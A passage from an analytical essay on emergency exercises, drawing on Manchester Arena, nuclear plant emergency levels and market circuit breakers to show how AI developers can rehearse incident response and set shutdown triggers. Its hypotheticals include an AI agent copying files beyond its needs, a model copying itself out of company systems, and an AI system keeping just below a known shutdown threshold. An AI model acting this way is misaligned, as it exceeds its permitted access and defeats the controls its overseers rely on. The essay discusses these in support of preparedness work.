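The students also chose their own training sessions, so the more careful ones may have signed up earlier. Those who had trained scored slightly higher on a short test of reflective thinking. The difference in decisions remained when the researchers adjusted for this and for grades, and it was larger among students who played within three days of the case, where the groups should have been most alike. Sellier and colleagues had the written answers coded and found that trained students gave fewer reasons for racing, an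 average of 1.45 against 2.07, but not significantly more reasons for withdrawing. The training seems to have weakened the arguments for racing in students' minds more than it strengthened the arguments against. Most of the trained students still chose to race.

### Premortems and devil's advocates

Other techniques change how a meeting is run without trying to change the people in it. In a premortem, which Gary Klein devised, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 students to consider a university's plan for a flu epidemic. They randomly assigned the students to a premortem, to one of several other ways of criticising the plan, or to no evaluation. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan the most, but this is an improvement only if the plan deserved less confidence. The study was also not an independent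 test, because Klein was evaluating his own technique.

Advocates of premortems often say the technique makes people 30% better at identifying why a plan might fail. The figure comes from a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, who counted the reasons people gave for imagined outcomes. A longer list of reasons is useful to a planner but not necessarily more accurate.

A devil's advocate is assigned to attack whatever the group proposes. In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared this with other methods in groups of business students working on a company's strategy. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better recommendations than groups that aimed for consensus, but people in the consensus groups were happier with their group and more willing to accept its decision. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues later found that someone who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking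 than an appointed devil's advocate.

The finding about satisfaction suggests why companies might drop the practice even if it works. Nemeth's result suggests that they could easily improve the exercise by inviting an employee who already thinks the shutdown threshold is too high.

### What a student at a desk can't show

All of these studies measure how individuals or temporary groups think. The students in the racing case decided alone, while the Challenger engineers had a customer pressing them to launch and bosses who could overrule them. Debiasing training might have helped the engineers find and present the pattern in their data, but it would not have given them the authority to stop the launch.

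Training could still reduce institutional bias indirectly, if it made a manager less biased and that manager listened to the engineers. But if Vaughan is right about the power of routines, the next exercise or launch meeting will push the manager back toward the old bias. To find out whether exercises correct institutional bias, researchers have to vary the institution's pressures and measure what changes.

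Researchers of nuclear crises have used war games as experiments. Reddie and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2018 that this could work if many people played the same game under different conditions. Their online game, SIGNAL, let them vary the nuclear weapons available to players. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a crisis game with 580 players, in groups that each acted as the cabinet of an imaginary country. They varied whether a group had a cyber weapon that could disable its rival's nuclear command system, and whether its own system was vulnerable. Groups that felt vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons first. Groups that were overconfident in their own cyber weapon posed the greater danger because they planned more aggressive attacks.

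An AI developer could adapt this design to commercial pressure. Every team would receive the same series of injects about an AI agent that has started copying files it doesn't need. Half of the teams, chosen at random, would be told that the company is due to launch the agent as a product tomorrow, and the rest that the launch is six months away. The harm the agent could do and the number of people who already rely on it would be the same for all teams. Organisers would record whether each team stops the agent, and after which inject. A government could vary political stakes in the same way, for instance by making the developer a "national champion", a dilemma that came up in exercises the research organisation RAND held in Europe.

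A company might object that the cost of a delayed launch is a legitimate reason to wait for better evidence. Before deciding what to do, each team should therefore write down how likely it thinks it is that the agent is out of control. The launch date is not evidence about the agent, so teams facing a launch tomorrow should give about the same estimates as the other teams. If their estimates are lower, commercial pressure has distorted their judgment of the facts, and an assessor from outside the company might help. If their estimates are the same but they wait longer, they have understood the danger and put the company's revenue first. A better assessor would not change that, so the company would have to give the decision to someone who is not responsible for revenue.

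Some teams should also get a version in which the evidence suggests the agent is harmless. Otherwise, a team that shuts down everything would look unbiased.

Suppose the company runs the exercise with 80 teams of five, 40 in each group. By the last inject, 32 of the 40 teams with a distant launch (80%) have stopped the agent, compared with 20 of the 40 with a launch tomorrow (50%), a gap of 30 percentage points. The margin of error on a gap between two percentages is roughly 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n), where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n is the number of teams in each group. Here it comes to 20 points, so the true gap is probably between 10 and 50 points.

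| Teams in each group | People needed | Margin of error | Probable range of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 | ±40 points | −10 to 70 |
| 40 | 400 | ±20 points | 10 to 50 |
| 160 | 1,600 | ±10 points | 20 to 40 |

With ten teams in each group, the same percentages would be consistent with no bias, and the formula is only approximate for groups that small. Recording when each team stops the agent, rather than only whether it does, provides more information and would allow somewhat smaller groups, but the organisers would have to decide how to count teams that never stop it.

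If a company's own managers are slow to act when a launch is near, the cause might be the company or the sort of people it hires. Organisers could check by putting outsiders in the managers' roles in some teams. If the outsiders delay just as much, the bias probably comes from the institution. Nobody in the exercise will lose a real bonus, so the measured gap between versions may be smaller than it would be in a real crisis. It could also be too large if players guess the purpose and exaggerate how greedy executives are. That is a reason not to tell them that another version exists.

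To find out whether exercises correct the bias, the company would measure the gap, run its usual exercises for a year, and measure the gap again with a new scenario. If teams decided faster but the gap stayed the same, the exercises would have sped up the response without reducing its bias. Ideally, similar teams would skip the exercises, to show whether the gap would have changed anyway.

Detecting a change in the gap takes far more teams than detecting the gap itself. Suppose a year of exercises cut the gap from 30 points to 15. With 40 teams in each group, the margin of error on the change would be about 28 points, so the company could easily mistake a real improvement for chance. It would need roughly 140 teams in each group, both before and after the year of exercises. Measuring the gap just once requires 80 teams, which would take 80 years for a company that ran one tabletop a year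 with one team. Developers would have to pool their results or use short exercises that one person can complete in an hour.

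## Why lessons from exercises fail to reach the real event

Some exercises expose a serious fault long before a disaster and still make no difference to the response. Transfer, which means applying what people learned in an exercise to a real event, can fail because participants learned the wrong thing or because the organisation found a fault and did not fix it. The response to the 2017 Manchester bombing is a well-documented example, because a public inquiry reconstructed it minute by minute and examined the earlier exercises.

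### Exercise Winchester Accord

In May 2016, the emergency services in Greater Manchester held an exercise called Winchester Accord, a mock attack by suicide bombers and gunmen on the Trafford Centre, a shopping centre. Firefighters arrived an hour and a half late, according to The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry*, a report from the inquiry's hearings. BBC News' *Manchester Arena attack* adds that the services took more than two hours to send in triage teams, who sort casualties by urgency. The ambulance service warned that a similar delay in a real attack would cost lives.

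The weak point was the force duty officer, the police inspector who takes initial command of a major incident. This one person had to direct the armed officers and keep the fire and ambulance services informed. During the exercise the duty officer couldn't keep up, and the other services couldn't get through. An AI company has the same weak point if its head of security must contain a theft while briefing the board, the cloud provider and the government.

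Two fire officers tried to get the problem fixed. Michael Lawlor contacted the police about the communications failure. John Fletcher emailed a police officer to suggest a one-day course on what each service could do. Fletcher hoped the course would help stop the "repetition of the same learning outcomes from multiple exercises", which suggests that the problem had come up in exercises before Winchester Accord.

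The Independent reported that in July 2016 Exercise Sherman simulated an attack in the City Room, a public area outside the main doors of Manchester Arena. In March 2017, the emergency services held a tabletop exercise called Hawk River. The police officer responsible for declaring a marauding terrorist attack said there were too many other tasks to give the fire and ambulance services a "running commentary".

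### The night of the bombing

The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022) described what happened after a suicide bomber killed 22 people in the arena's City Room as a concert ended on 22 May 2017.

| Time | Minutes after the first emergency call | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22:31 | 0 | A member of the public calls the police |
| 22:34 | 3 | The force duty officer, Inspector Dale Sexton, learns of the attack, and the police notify the fire service's control room |
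| 22:40 | 9 | The duty fire liaison officer sends crews to Philips Park, a fire station three miles from the arena |
| 22:43 | 12 | Armed police make a first check of the City Room |
| 22:47 | 16 | Sexton declares Operation Plato, the plan for a marauding armed attack |
| 22:53 | 22 | The first paramedic enters the City Room |
| 23:15 | 44 | Two more paramedics enter |
| 23:39 | 68 | The last living casualty leaves the City Room |
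| 00:15 | 104 | The fire service learns that Sexton has declared Operation Plato |
| 00:36 | 125 | The first fire engine reaches the scene |
| 00:57 | 146 | Greater Manchester Police declare a major incident |

Distance had almost nothing to do with the fire service's delay. Some of its crews started at Manchester Central fire station, and ambulances that gathered there later in the evening reached the arena in about two minutes. But the crews drove to Philips Park instead. Fire engines did not start gathering at Manchester Central until 00:02, and the first one did not reach the arena for another 34 minutes.

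Detection was also fast, as the fire control room knew about the attack within three minutes. Nearly all of the two hours was spent escalating and deciding. Even at the end, information was not reaching everyone who needed it. At 00:15, Lawlor learned at police headquarters that Sexton had declared Operation Plato. In the same minute, the fire control room told another fire officer that it had not been declared.

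Police, arena staff and members of the public carried the injured out on advertising hoardings, crowd barriers and tables, while the fire service had proper stretchers. Sir John Saunders, who chaired the inquiry, concluded that one of the dead, John Atkinson, would probably have survived with a better response. He found a remote possibility that Saffie-Rose Roussos could have survived, and concluded that the other 20 could not have.

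Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* (2022) reports that Sexton rejected the usual explanation for his silence, telling the inquiry he had not been overwhelmed. He said he had kept the declaration from the other services because he feared they would not send key responders into the City Room. If he is right, the fault lay partly in the default response to a declaration, and a better phone line would not have helped. Saunders ruled that Sexton had too much to do and overlooked the call. The duty officer had struggled in the same way during Winchester Accord, which supports Saunders's ruling.

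### Why a year was not enough

*Manchester Arena bombing inquiry* (Ng, 2021) reported that the police inspectorate raised its concerns with a senior officer, an assistant chief constable, about six months before the bombing. An inspector said the duty officer risked becoming overburdened and that the force needed to act urgently.

Superintendent Craig Thompson took over command of the armed response from Sexton after midnight. According to Hello Rayo's *Something went wrong with emergency response to arena attack, inquiry told*, Thompson had not heard about the inspectorate's warning or the communication problems of 2016. He said he couldn't take over sooner because he couldn't reach Sexton by phone. By then the force had three different plans for Operation Plato, and officers disagreed about which to follow.

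Winchester Accord also gave the police an easy excuse for the overload, because the exercise was testing whether the duty officer could work from police headquarters instead of the usual control room.

A shortage of money may explain part of the inaction, since the inquiry heard that funding cuts had hit big-city police forces especially hard. But the services made two of the most obvious fixes quickly. By the end of June 2017, less than six weeks after the bombing, they had a dedicated line to the duty officer and a shared radio channel that their control rooms tested three times a day, according to Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service. The channel had been proposed before the attack. At 23:58 on the night of the bombing, police operators tried it to see who was listening, and the fire control room answered.

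Greater Manchester Police admitted in 2022 that it had not acted on lessons from earlier exercises that could have lightened the duty officer's load.

The hospitals performed better that night. The inquiry found that the ambulance service's draft plan for sharing patients among hospitals worked well, and that staff were waiting when the casualties arrived. A likely reason is that a hospital can fix its own problems and benefits from doing so. The duty officer's workload was a police problem, but the people who complained about it worked for the fire service and had no power to change it.

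### Hurricane Pam and Crimson Contagion

Commentators often cite Hurricane Pam, a FEMA-funded exercise held in July 2004, as an example of this failure. It simulated a slow-moving Category 3 hurricane hitting New Orleans, and its organisers meant it to produce plans, not to test existing ones. *Hurricane Katrina*, the US Senate's report on the real storm of August 2005, found that officials had used some ideas from the draft plans with some success but had not heeded many of the exercise's warnings. The US House of Representatives' *A Failure of Initiative* also judged that officials had only partly applied the lessons.

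In 2019, the US health department (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated an influenza pandemic that began in China and was expected to make 110 million Americans ill. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) groups its findings under seven headings, starting with legal authority, funding and planning. The government took little action on many of the lessons, according to HuffPost's summary of a New York Times investigation.

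| Exercise | What it found | What changed before the event | What did not | Time available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winchester Accord | One police officer had too much to do, and other services could not get information | Little that helped on the night | The officer's workload and the lines of communication | 12 months |
| Hurricane Pam | A major hurricane would overwhelm state and local agencies | Officials had draft plans and used parts of them | The plans were unfinished | 13 months |
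| Crimson Contagion | The country was unprepared for a pandemic | Little | Many of the problems it found | 2 to 3 months after the draft report |

The last column matters most. A year is plenty of time to install a phone line and should be enough to finish an evacuation plan. The HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) is dated October, and its final version is dated January 2020. US health officials learned of the new virus on 30 December, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022). Nobody could have changed the law and rebuilt the country's medical stockpiles in so little time, so Crimson Contagion is weak evidence that organisations ignore what exercises teach them.

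The evidence is stronger if the findings were already known. Pulse Uganda's *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, a reprint of the New York Times investigation, describes an earlier review of the US response to Ebola, which found weaknesses even in measuring how fast the virus was spreading. In Louisiana too, much of the delay came before the exercise. Officials began seeking federal money for hurricane planning in 1999 and waited about five years for it.

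All three cases also come from a biased sample. Investigators look for ignored warnings after a disaster, and if the disaster is large enough, they usually find some. Few people investigate a response that went well because somebody fixed a fault the year before. Greater Manchester Police says that reviewing and testing its plans with other services has helped it in several major incidents since 2017. The force has an interest in saying so, but such successes would rarely lead to a public inquiry.

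### The same findings in report after report

There are signs that the same problems keep appearing in after-action reports, which suggests that organisations don't usually fix what exercises reveal. The UK's Emergency Planning College found common and persistent problems when it summarised lessons from 24 exercises and incidents since 2005, according to *Crisis Exercises Are you wasting your time and money*. Eric Holdeman, a former emergency manager in Washington State, complains that "lessons learned" are almost always just "lessons observed", because nobody acts on them.

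However, a finding can recur even when people have acted on it. Communication between agencies will go wrong to some extent in any large emergency, so "improve communication" could appear in every report even if communication improved each time. Checking whether a problem was fixed requires comparing reports on the same organisation over time to see whether the particular fault came back, as it did in Manchester.

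Researchers have long seen the value of comparing after-action reports. Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger (2012), in *Use of After Action Reports (AARs) to Promote Organizational and Systems Learning*, treated the reports as a way for whole systems to learn, not only single agencies. But *Emergency planning and management in health care*, a review of research needs in the UK, found that nobody had made a structured attempt to collect and compare them on a larger scale. Follow-up is rare internationally as well. Brennan and Abimbola (2024), in *A conceptual learning analysis of paired after action and intra action reviews*, searched a World Health Organization website for reviews with a comparable later review and found three pairs, from Nigeria, Botswana and South Sudan.

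*Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security* suggests some reasons for the poor record. Reviews work best when they involve a broad range of people, leave time for reflection and look for root causes, but fear of legal liability and political reaction discourages organisations from running them this way. A company that has just learned that its best model would be easy to steal has reason to worry about both.

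### How exercises teach the wrong lesson

Winchester Accord at least went wrong where everyone could see it. Other exercises hide faults or teach participants habits that fail in a real emergency.

One cause is announcing the date of an exercise, which lets staff reread the plan and make sure the right people are in the building, as the hospital staff in Riyadh could. On the night of the Manchester bombing, the police officer with overall strategic command heard about the attack 21 minutes after the first call and needed another 23 minutes to reach headquarters. In an announced exercise, she would probably have been there at the start. The inquiry recommended that national bodies consider regular training that recreates the stress and pace of an attack without notice. Greater Manchester's services held a no-notice exercise, Powerhouse, in November 2017.

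Exercises also compress time. *Emergency planning and management in health care* warns that they tend to cover every function and every issue within the session. A tabletop usually starts with everyone already in the room, but the strategic commanders in Manchester met at 04:15, almost six hours after the bomb, once they had all arrived. Organisers can correct this without running the whole exercise in real time by having players telephone whoever is on the night rota and wait until someone answers.

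According to the same review, exercises tend to rehearse familiar events that go to plan. Scripting a success, like the landing in Millennium Challenge, lets organisers finish on time but keeps them from learning where the plan fails. They should let players fail and then continue the exercise.

Help also arrives too reliably in many scenarios, because a facilitator can supply it with one sentence. Players then learn to assume that other organisations have turned up. In the real Manchester response, most police officers and paramedics didn't notice that the fire service was missing. Organisers could test for this by quietly removing one agency from the exercise after ten minutes and timing how long it takes anyone to ask where it is. An AI company could remove its cloud provider from an exercise in the same way.

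If senior leaders stay away from exercises, they don't practise the hardest decisions, which they will have to make in a real event. Harm can follow even when leaders miss only the findings, as when Thompson inherited a problem that the force had known about for a year. Organisers should draw players from the real duty rota and brief everyone who might have to take over. Exercises can also leave out more junior people. The inquiry recommended including the fire control room, which passes on most of the messages, and ambulance staff without specialist training.

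Evaluators who report to the sponsor have a reason to be lenient, and they may also believe what the sponsor tells them. After the bombing, the police told an official review that they could prove Sexton had notified the other services about Operation Plato. He hadn't, and the force's leaders still didn't know that more than nine months after the attack. Saunders accepted that the chief constable had repeated what he had heard and was not trying to deceive anyone. Outside evaluators with access to phone and radio logs would be harder to mislead. Independence isn't enough, though, because the inspectorate was independent and had identified the right problem in 2016.

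Practice can also build a habit that is wrong in the real event. The Winchester Accord exercise simulated an attack by gunmen, and plans for such attacks keep unprotected rescuers out of places where a gunman might be. The bomber in Manchester had no armed accomplices on the scene, but mistaken reports of a shooter helped to keep fire crews three miles away. Nobody has shown that earlier exercises made the crews more cautious, and missing information was probably the larger cause. Still, an organisation that rehearses only attacks with gunmen is likely to assume that a real attack involves them. The inquiry's remedy was to change the default so that specialist teams go forward unless there is good evidence that they shouldn't. Organisers could also alternate between scenarios that call for caution and scenarios in which caution does harm.

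The simplest failure is a fix with no owner or deadline. Fletcher's email made a sensible request to another officer, but no one had to act on it. According to the Emergency Planning College, the UK government has since committed to publishing a regular digest of lessons. More people will see the lessons, but reading them doesn't make anyone responsible for the fixes. Saunders, by contrast, required the organisations responsible for many of his recommendations to provide written statements about six months after his report, and he planned to question some of the witnesses at hearings in 2023. A company's board could follow up exercise findings in the same way.

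### Exercise data mistaken for the real thing

An exercise can even cause an emergency. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed staff simulated data that looked like a large Soviet attack on the United States. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says a technician had mistakenly put a training tape into a NORAD computer, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* says the apparent cause was routine testing of an overworked computer system.

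The false data ran for three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, and NORAD needed eight minutes from when the data first appeared to be confident there was no attack. That was much faster than Hawaii's correction of its 2018 false missile alert, but nuclear commanders may have only a few minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, said at the time that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. People who have seen many false alarms may assume that the next one is false too. If an AI company put simulated thefts into its live security logs to train its engineers, they might shut down a data centre over a fake theft, or ignore a real one because they took it for a test. The safest course is to run simulations on separate machines. If the company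 has to use the live system, someone outside the exercise should hold a list of the fakes and be available throughout.

### If the exercise found the fault, did it work?

In the Manchester case, supporters of exercises can reasonably argue that Winchester Accord found one of the most important faults a year in advance, without anyone dying, and that the police were responsible for failing to fix it. Without the exercise, the fire service would have had less evidence for its complaint, and the inquiry would have had less reason to find a "significant missed opportunity".

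This is a fair defence of Winchester Accord, but if the exercise did its job by finding the fault, any gain in speed depended on somebody else repairing it. Practice alone doesn't seem to have been enough, because communications failed in much the same way after at least two more exercises. Different people may have taken part each time, so this isn't a clean test, but an organisation whose staff change jobs and work shifts will always have that problem.

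The defence also makes repeat exercises harder to justify. Hawk River may have had other uses, but on communication it mostly confirmed what the police could have learned from Winchester Accord. The time would have been better spent on the phone line. An organisation with a long list of unfixed faults should usually fix some of them before it runs another exercise, then test the repairs with a short drill.

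The number of exercises is not a good measure of readiness either. Greater Manchester held at least three relevant exercises in the year or so before the bombing, one of them set in the room where the bomb went off. A regulator would have learned more by asking which faults the exercises had found and how long each took to fix. The line to the duty officer took 13 months to fix and was not repaired until after the bombing.

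## Whether pre-set triggers and continuous testing can replace drills

After Winchester Accord, Greater Manchester needed a phone line and a lighter workload for one officer more than another exercise. Some critics argue that organisations could replace most drills with rules that settle the response in advance, or with tests that run all year. US nuclear power is the best case for examining this argument, because its plants combine fixed triggers with timed practice and report the results to a regulator.

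### How a nuclear plant declares an emergency

A nuclear plant's emergency action levels are preset readings or events, such as a radiation monitor passing a certain value, that oblige staff to declare an emergency. *Emergency Action Level*, a state information page from the Arizona Emergency Information Network, calls the response "graded" because it depends on how serious the threat is. The lowest of the four emergency classes, an unusual event, mainly puts people on notice. An alert brings in emergency staff as a precaution. A site area emergency is more serious, and in a general emergency the plant also recommends ways to protect the public, such as evacuation.

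Under a 2011 rule from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US nuclear plants, staff must be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the readings becoming available to them. They must also be able to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring it. Outsiders should therefore hear about an emergency within half an hour of the readings, compared with 47 hours in the hypothetical theft of a model's weights.

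The first clock starts when the reading is available, even if nobody has looked at it, so slow recognition counts against the plant. NEI's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013), from the industry's trade association, adds that staff may not treat the 15 minutes as a chance to fix the fault and avoid declaring. This removes a temptation for a company that doesn't want to alarm its neighbours. The shift manager in the control room can make the declaration without first contacting an executive.

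The NRC requires plants to be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes, but they do not have to do so every time, because operators may have more urgent work to keep the public safe. The NRC can accept a delay if the authorities could still have protected people and the plant could not reasonably have foreseen and prevented the cause of the delay.

### Scoring the practice

Plants report a drill and exercise performance score, which covers classifying the emergency, notifying the authorities and recommending how to protect the public.

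Score = 100 × (tasks done on time and accurately ÷ opportunities to do them)

Both numbers cover the last eight quarters and include real emergencies as well as drills. A score of 90% or more is green, and the plant can deal with its own mistakes. A score below 90% but at least 70% is white and can bring extra inspection. A score below 70% is yellow, and the NRC gets involved in the corrections. The NRC was still using these thresholds in August 2025.

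In an example from NEI's guideline, a plant succeeds in 63 of 72 opportunities over two years. Its score of 87.5% is rated white. If no old results drop out of the count, the plant needs 18 more successes in a row to reach 81 out of 90, the 90% required to return to green. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2020) estimates that a full-scale drill offers eight opportunities, so three flawless extra drills would be enough.

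NRC staff discussed limiting the number of opportunities that count, but decided against it because they wanted struggling plants to practise more. They also worried that a plant might use the same few people every year and coach them through "dress rehearsals" before the drill that counted. The NRC therefore added a second score, the share of key staff who have taken part in a drill, exercise or real event in the past two years, with a threshold of 80%. An AI company that published only its response times would need a similar check.

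The 90% threshold has a fairly weak basis. NRC staff looked at exercise reports from 1994 to 1997 and estimated that plants had failed 51 of 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of 96%. They assumed a task had gone well if inspectors reported no problem with it. They then subtracted a margin for normal variation, which the NRC concedes they did not calculate rigorously, and rounded up from 87% to 90%. A plant can therefore fail nearly three times as often as the average plant did in the 1990s and still be rated green.

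### High scores and missed emergencies

Between 2000 and 2009, the NRC found 13 real events in which a plant declared an emergency too late or not at all, even though scores for classifying emergencies in drills remained high. The events belonged to the two lowest emergency classes, and none required measures to protect the public. The NRC still concluded that the score "has not prevented" late declarations and turned the 15-minute goal for declaring an emergency into a requirement.

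These cases show that high drill scores don't guarantee success in real emergencies, but not that drills are useless. It would help to know how many real emergencies plants faced in that decade. Thirteen failures in 300 emergencies would be a rate of about 4%, much the same as in the exercises of the 1990s, but 13 in 50 would be 26%. It would also help to know whether the plants that declared late had lower drill scores than the rest.

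In any case, a real failure would barely lower the score. The NRC estimates that a typical plant has about 120 opportunities in two years. If a plant succeeded in every drill but failed in its only real emergency, it would score 119 ÷ 120, or 99%.

One of the missed emergencies happened at Oyster Creek in New Jersey. Early on 6 August 2005, sea grass clogged the plant's water intake screens. Over about an hour, the water level gauge fell past 0.94, the threshold for declaring an unusual event, then past 0.50, the threshold for an alert, and finally to zero. According to the NRC's *EA-05-199* (2006), a letter to the plant's owner, the operators did not recognise that the readings had crossed either threshold. They declared nothing, so the plant never called in its emergency staff.

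The trigger at Oyster Creek was clear, the readings were available and the people on duty had the authority to act, but somebody still had to compare the gauge with a table at three in the morning. An alarm linked to the threshold might have helped more than another drill or a better rule.

Recognition was also the slow stage in a drill at the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin on 1 August 2002. The simulated radiation reached the alert threshold at 07:45. Staff recognised this at 08:07 and declared the alert at 08:12, which was 27 minutes after the threshold was reached. The plant measured from 08:07, so it recorded a time of 5 minutes.

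NRC inspectors noticed the late declaration, but the plant's own review missed it. The NRC's *EA-05-191* (2005) reports that the emergency preparedness manager and a colleague later corrected the form and backdated it to make it look as if the plant had found the mistake itself. The manager pleaded guilty to giving the NRC a false document, and the NRC proposed a $60,000 penalty for the company. An AI company that opens its exercises with a confirmed theft also starts the clock late, so it doesn't measure how long staff take to confirm one.

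Drills had also become predictable. The NRC found that in almost every biennial exercise, the emergency rose through the four classes in order. Staff could never prevent the release of radiation, which always began after they had declared a general emergency and ended before the exercise did. Anyone who knew the pattern could prepare each declaration before the readings justified it. The 2011 rule required more varied scenarios, including attacks on the plant.

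Recent results for US reactors are good but provide little evidence about declaring emergencies. NRC (2026) placed 90 of 95 reactors in its top performance category for 2025, but that rating covers safety and security as a whole. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reports about 70% fewer serious findings a year since 2015 than in the previous 15 years. NRC staff attribute much of the drop to changes in the plants' equipment, and they cite the industry's better performance as a reason to inspect less. Together with earlier changes, their proposals would cut direct inspection hours by 38%.

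The commissioners have since agreed that inspectors will evaluate drills every two years instead of every year, according to a law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC will also stop leading plants' security drills by 2028 and observe them instead. Point Beach is a reason for caution about both changes, because without outside inspectors the plant's record would have continued to show 5 minutes.

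### What the substitutes speed up

Nuclear plants still rely on people to notice a reading and declare an emergency. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount. Some software companies deliberately break parts of their own live systems (fault injection). AI developers can also test their safeguards all year (continuous red-teaming).

| Method | Stages it shortens | Bias it reduces | Where bias can return |
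| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market circuit breaker | Every stage, for the one event it covers | Reluctance to stop trading in a crash | The choice of threshold and the length of the halt |
| Fault injection | Detection, recognition and execution | The assumption that alarms and backups work | The choice of which systems to leave alone |
| Continuous red-teaming | None directly, but it finds weaknesses before an incident | Overconfidence in safeguards | The definition of a serious weakness, and the decision on what to do about it |

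In US markets, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close halts trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall halts it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The index crossed the 7% threshold on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. Trading halted automatically each time, so nobody had to decide whether the situation was bad enough or weigh the trading fees an exchange would lose.

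But a halt can speed up the fall it is supposed to interrupt. Investors who expect one may rush to sell before it starts, which economists call the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing modelled this in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024) and found some support for it in market data. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% market move and closure for the day after a 7% move. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the system. A working group that reviewed the American halts of March 2020 concluded that they had calmed the market without causing harm, but the group included the exchanges that run those halts.

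Something similar could happen at AI companies. If a project team knows that a risk score of 80 will stop its work, it has a reason to find a way to score 79. An AI system working against its operators might also stay just below a threshold if it found out what the threshold was.

Share prices are also unusually well suited to triggers, because everyone can see the index and a 15-minute halt is easy to reverse. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that AI incidents often lack such clear boundaries. For example, if a model copied itself out of a company's systems but then failed to improve itself, it would be unclear how dangerous it was. Even with a clear trigger, US exchanges still rehearse the halt in industry-wide tests, and designated trading firms must join at least one a year.

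Fault injection is closer to a drill. Google has run company-wide disaster tests since 2006. Kripa Krishnan, who managed them, explained in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012) that the company breaks live systems and keeps key experts and leaders out to see whether everyone else can cope. Netflix wrote a program, Chaos Monkey, that switches off its servers at random during working hours, so its engineers have to build services that survive the loss. Netflix also practised losing a whole region of Amazon's cloud. When a real Amazon failure in September 2015 did little damage to its service, the company credited that practice. This is Netflix's own account, with no comparison group, but the practice was much more realistic than a tabletop exercise.

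An AI company could disconnect a data centre from the internet for ten minutes to check that it can. It could also send a dummy file the size of its model's weights out of the building and time how long the duty engineer takes to raise the alarm, as long as someone outside the test knows the file is fake. These tests would measure detection and execution better than any discussion. But they would put little commercial pressure on anyone, because managers would choose a quiet hour and know the system was coming back.

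Red-teaming mostly helps before an incident. Testers try to get dangerous answers out of a model despite its safeguards, and engineers fix the weaknesses they find. If testers find a weakness in March that a criminal would have found in June, the company has three more months to fix it. OpenAI's decision to put red-teaming ahead of drills makes sense if weak safeguards are the main danger.

However, attacking a safeguard doesn't test whether executives will act on a bad result. The Challenger launch went ahead despite the engineers' warning. Suppose testers report on Tuesday that one attack in 50 gets past the safeguards of a model that the company plans to release on Thursday. Somebody has to decide whether one in 50 is too many, and whether to disappoint customers and investors by delaying the release. The company could run thousands of attacks a year without learning what its chief executive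 would decide.

A company can test the decision separately in an experiment that pairs a bad red-teaming result with near and distant launch dates. It can also decide before testing starts which results will postpone the release.

### Promises, false alarms and who may pull the plug

Mengesha proposes a public registry of such precommitments. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans in advance, listing what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would set aside. Companies might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when a trigger was met. The bonds would help because carrying out a shutdown costs a company much more than promising one, and losing the bond would make breaking the promise expensive too. Mengesha would use drills and real incidents to update the scenarios, so the registry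 would not replace rehearsal.

Companies have reasons to resist fixed triggers. Such triggers limit managers' discretion, Mengesha notes, and vagueness is useful in bargaining with regulators and competitors. A bond also gives a developer a reason to pick a threshold it will never cross, so outsiders would need a say in choosing it. They may find it hard to agree, judging by officials' debates over thresholds in government exercises.

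Thresholds can also be too low. *Nuclear Plant Emergency Preparedness*, a critical account of the industry's record by the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a calculation error in one plant's threshold for a general emergency, the highest class, that could have led workers to declare one when nothing required it. The Union of Concerned Scientists was troubled to find so many violations involving action levels between 2004 and 2014, after three decades of tests and exercises.

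False alarms are a bigger problem when real incidents are rare. Suppose a company makes 10,000 large data transfers a year, one of which is a theft, and an automatic cut-off wrongly reacts to 1% of the harmless ones. False alarms would cut off the company's access to its systems about 100 times a year. If each interruption cost $200,000, the total would be $20 million, and the company would probably raise the threshold long before the end of the year. Mengesha also warns that false positives damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it.

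A duty engineer with the authority to cut off access could spend ten minutes checking each alert and dismiss most of the false ones. This delay is small compared with the nearly 13 hours that delegated authority would save in the hypothetical theft, and the company would have far fewer interruptions than with an automatic cut-off. Delegation depends on the engineer recognising a theft, which the operators at Oyster Creek might have found as hard as recognising an alert. It also depends on how the company treats mistakes, because if it reprimands the first engineer who cuts off access needlessly, the next one will probably phone an executive before acting.

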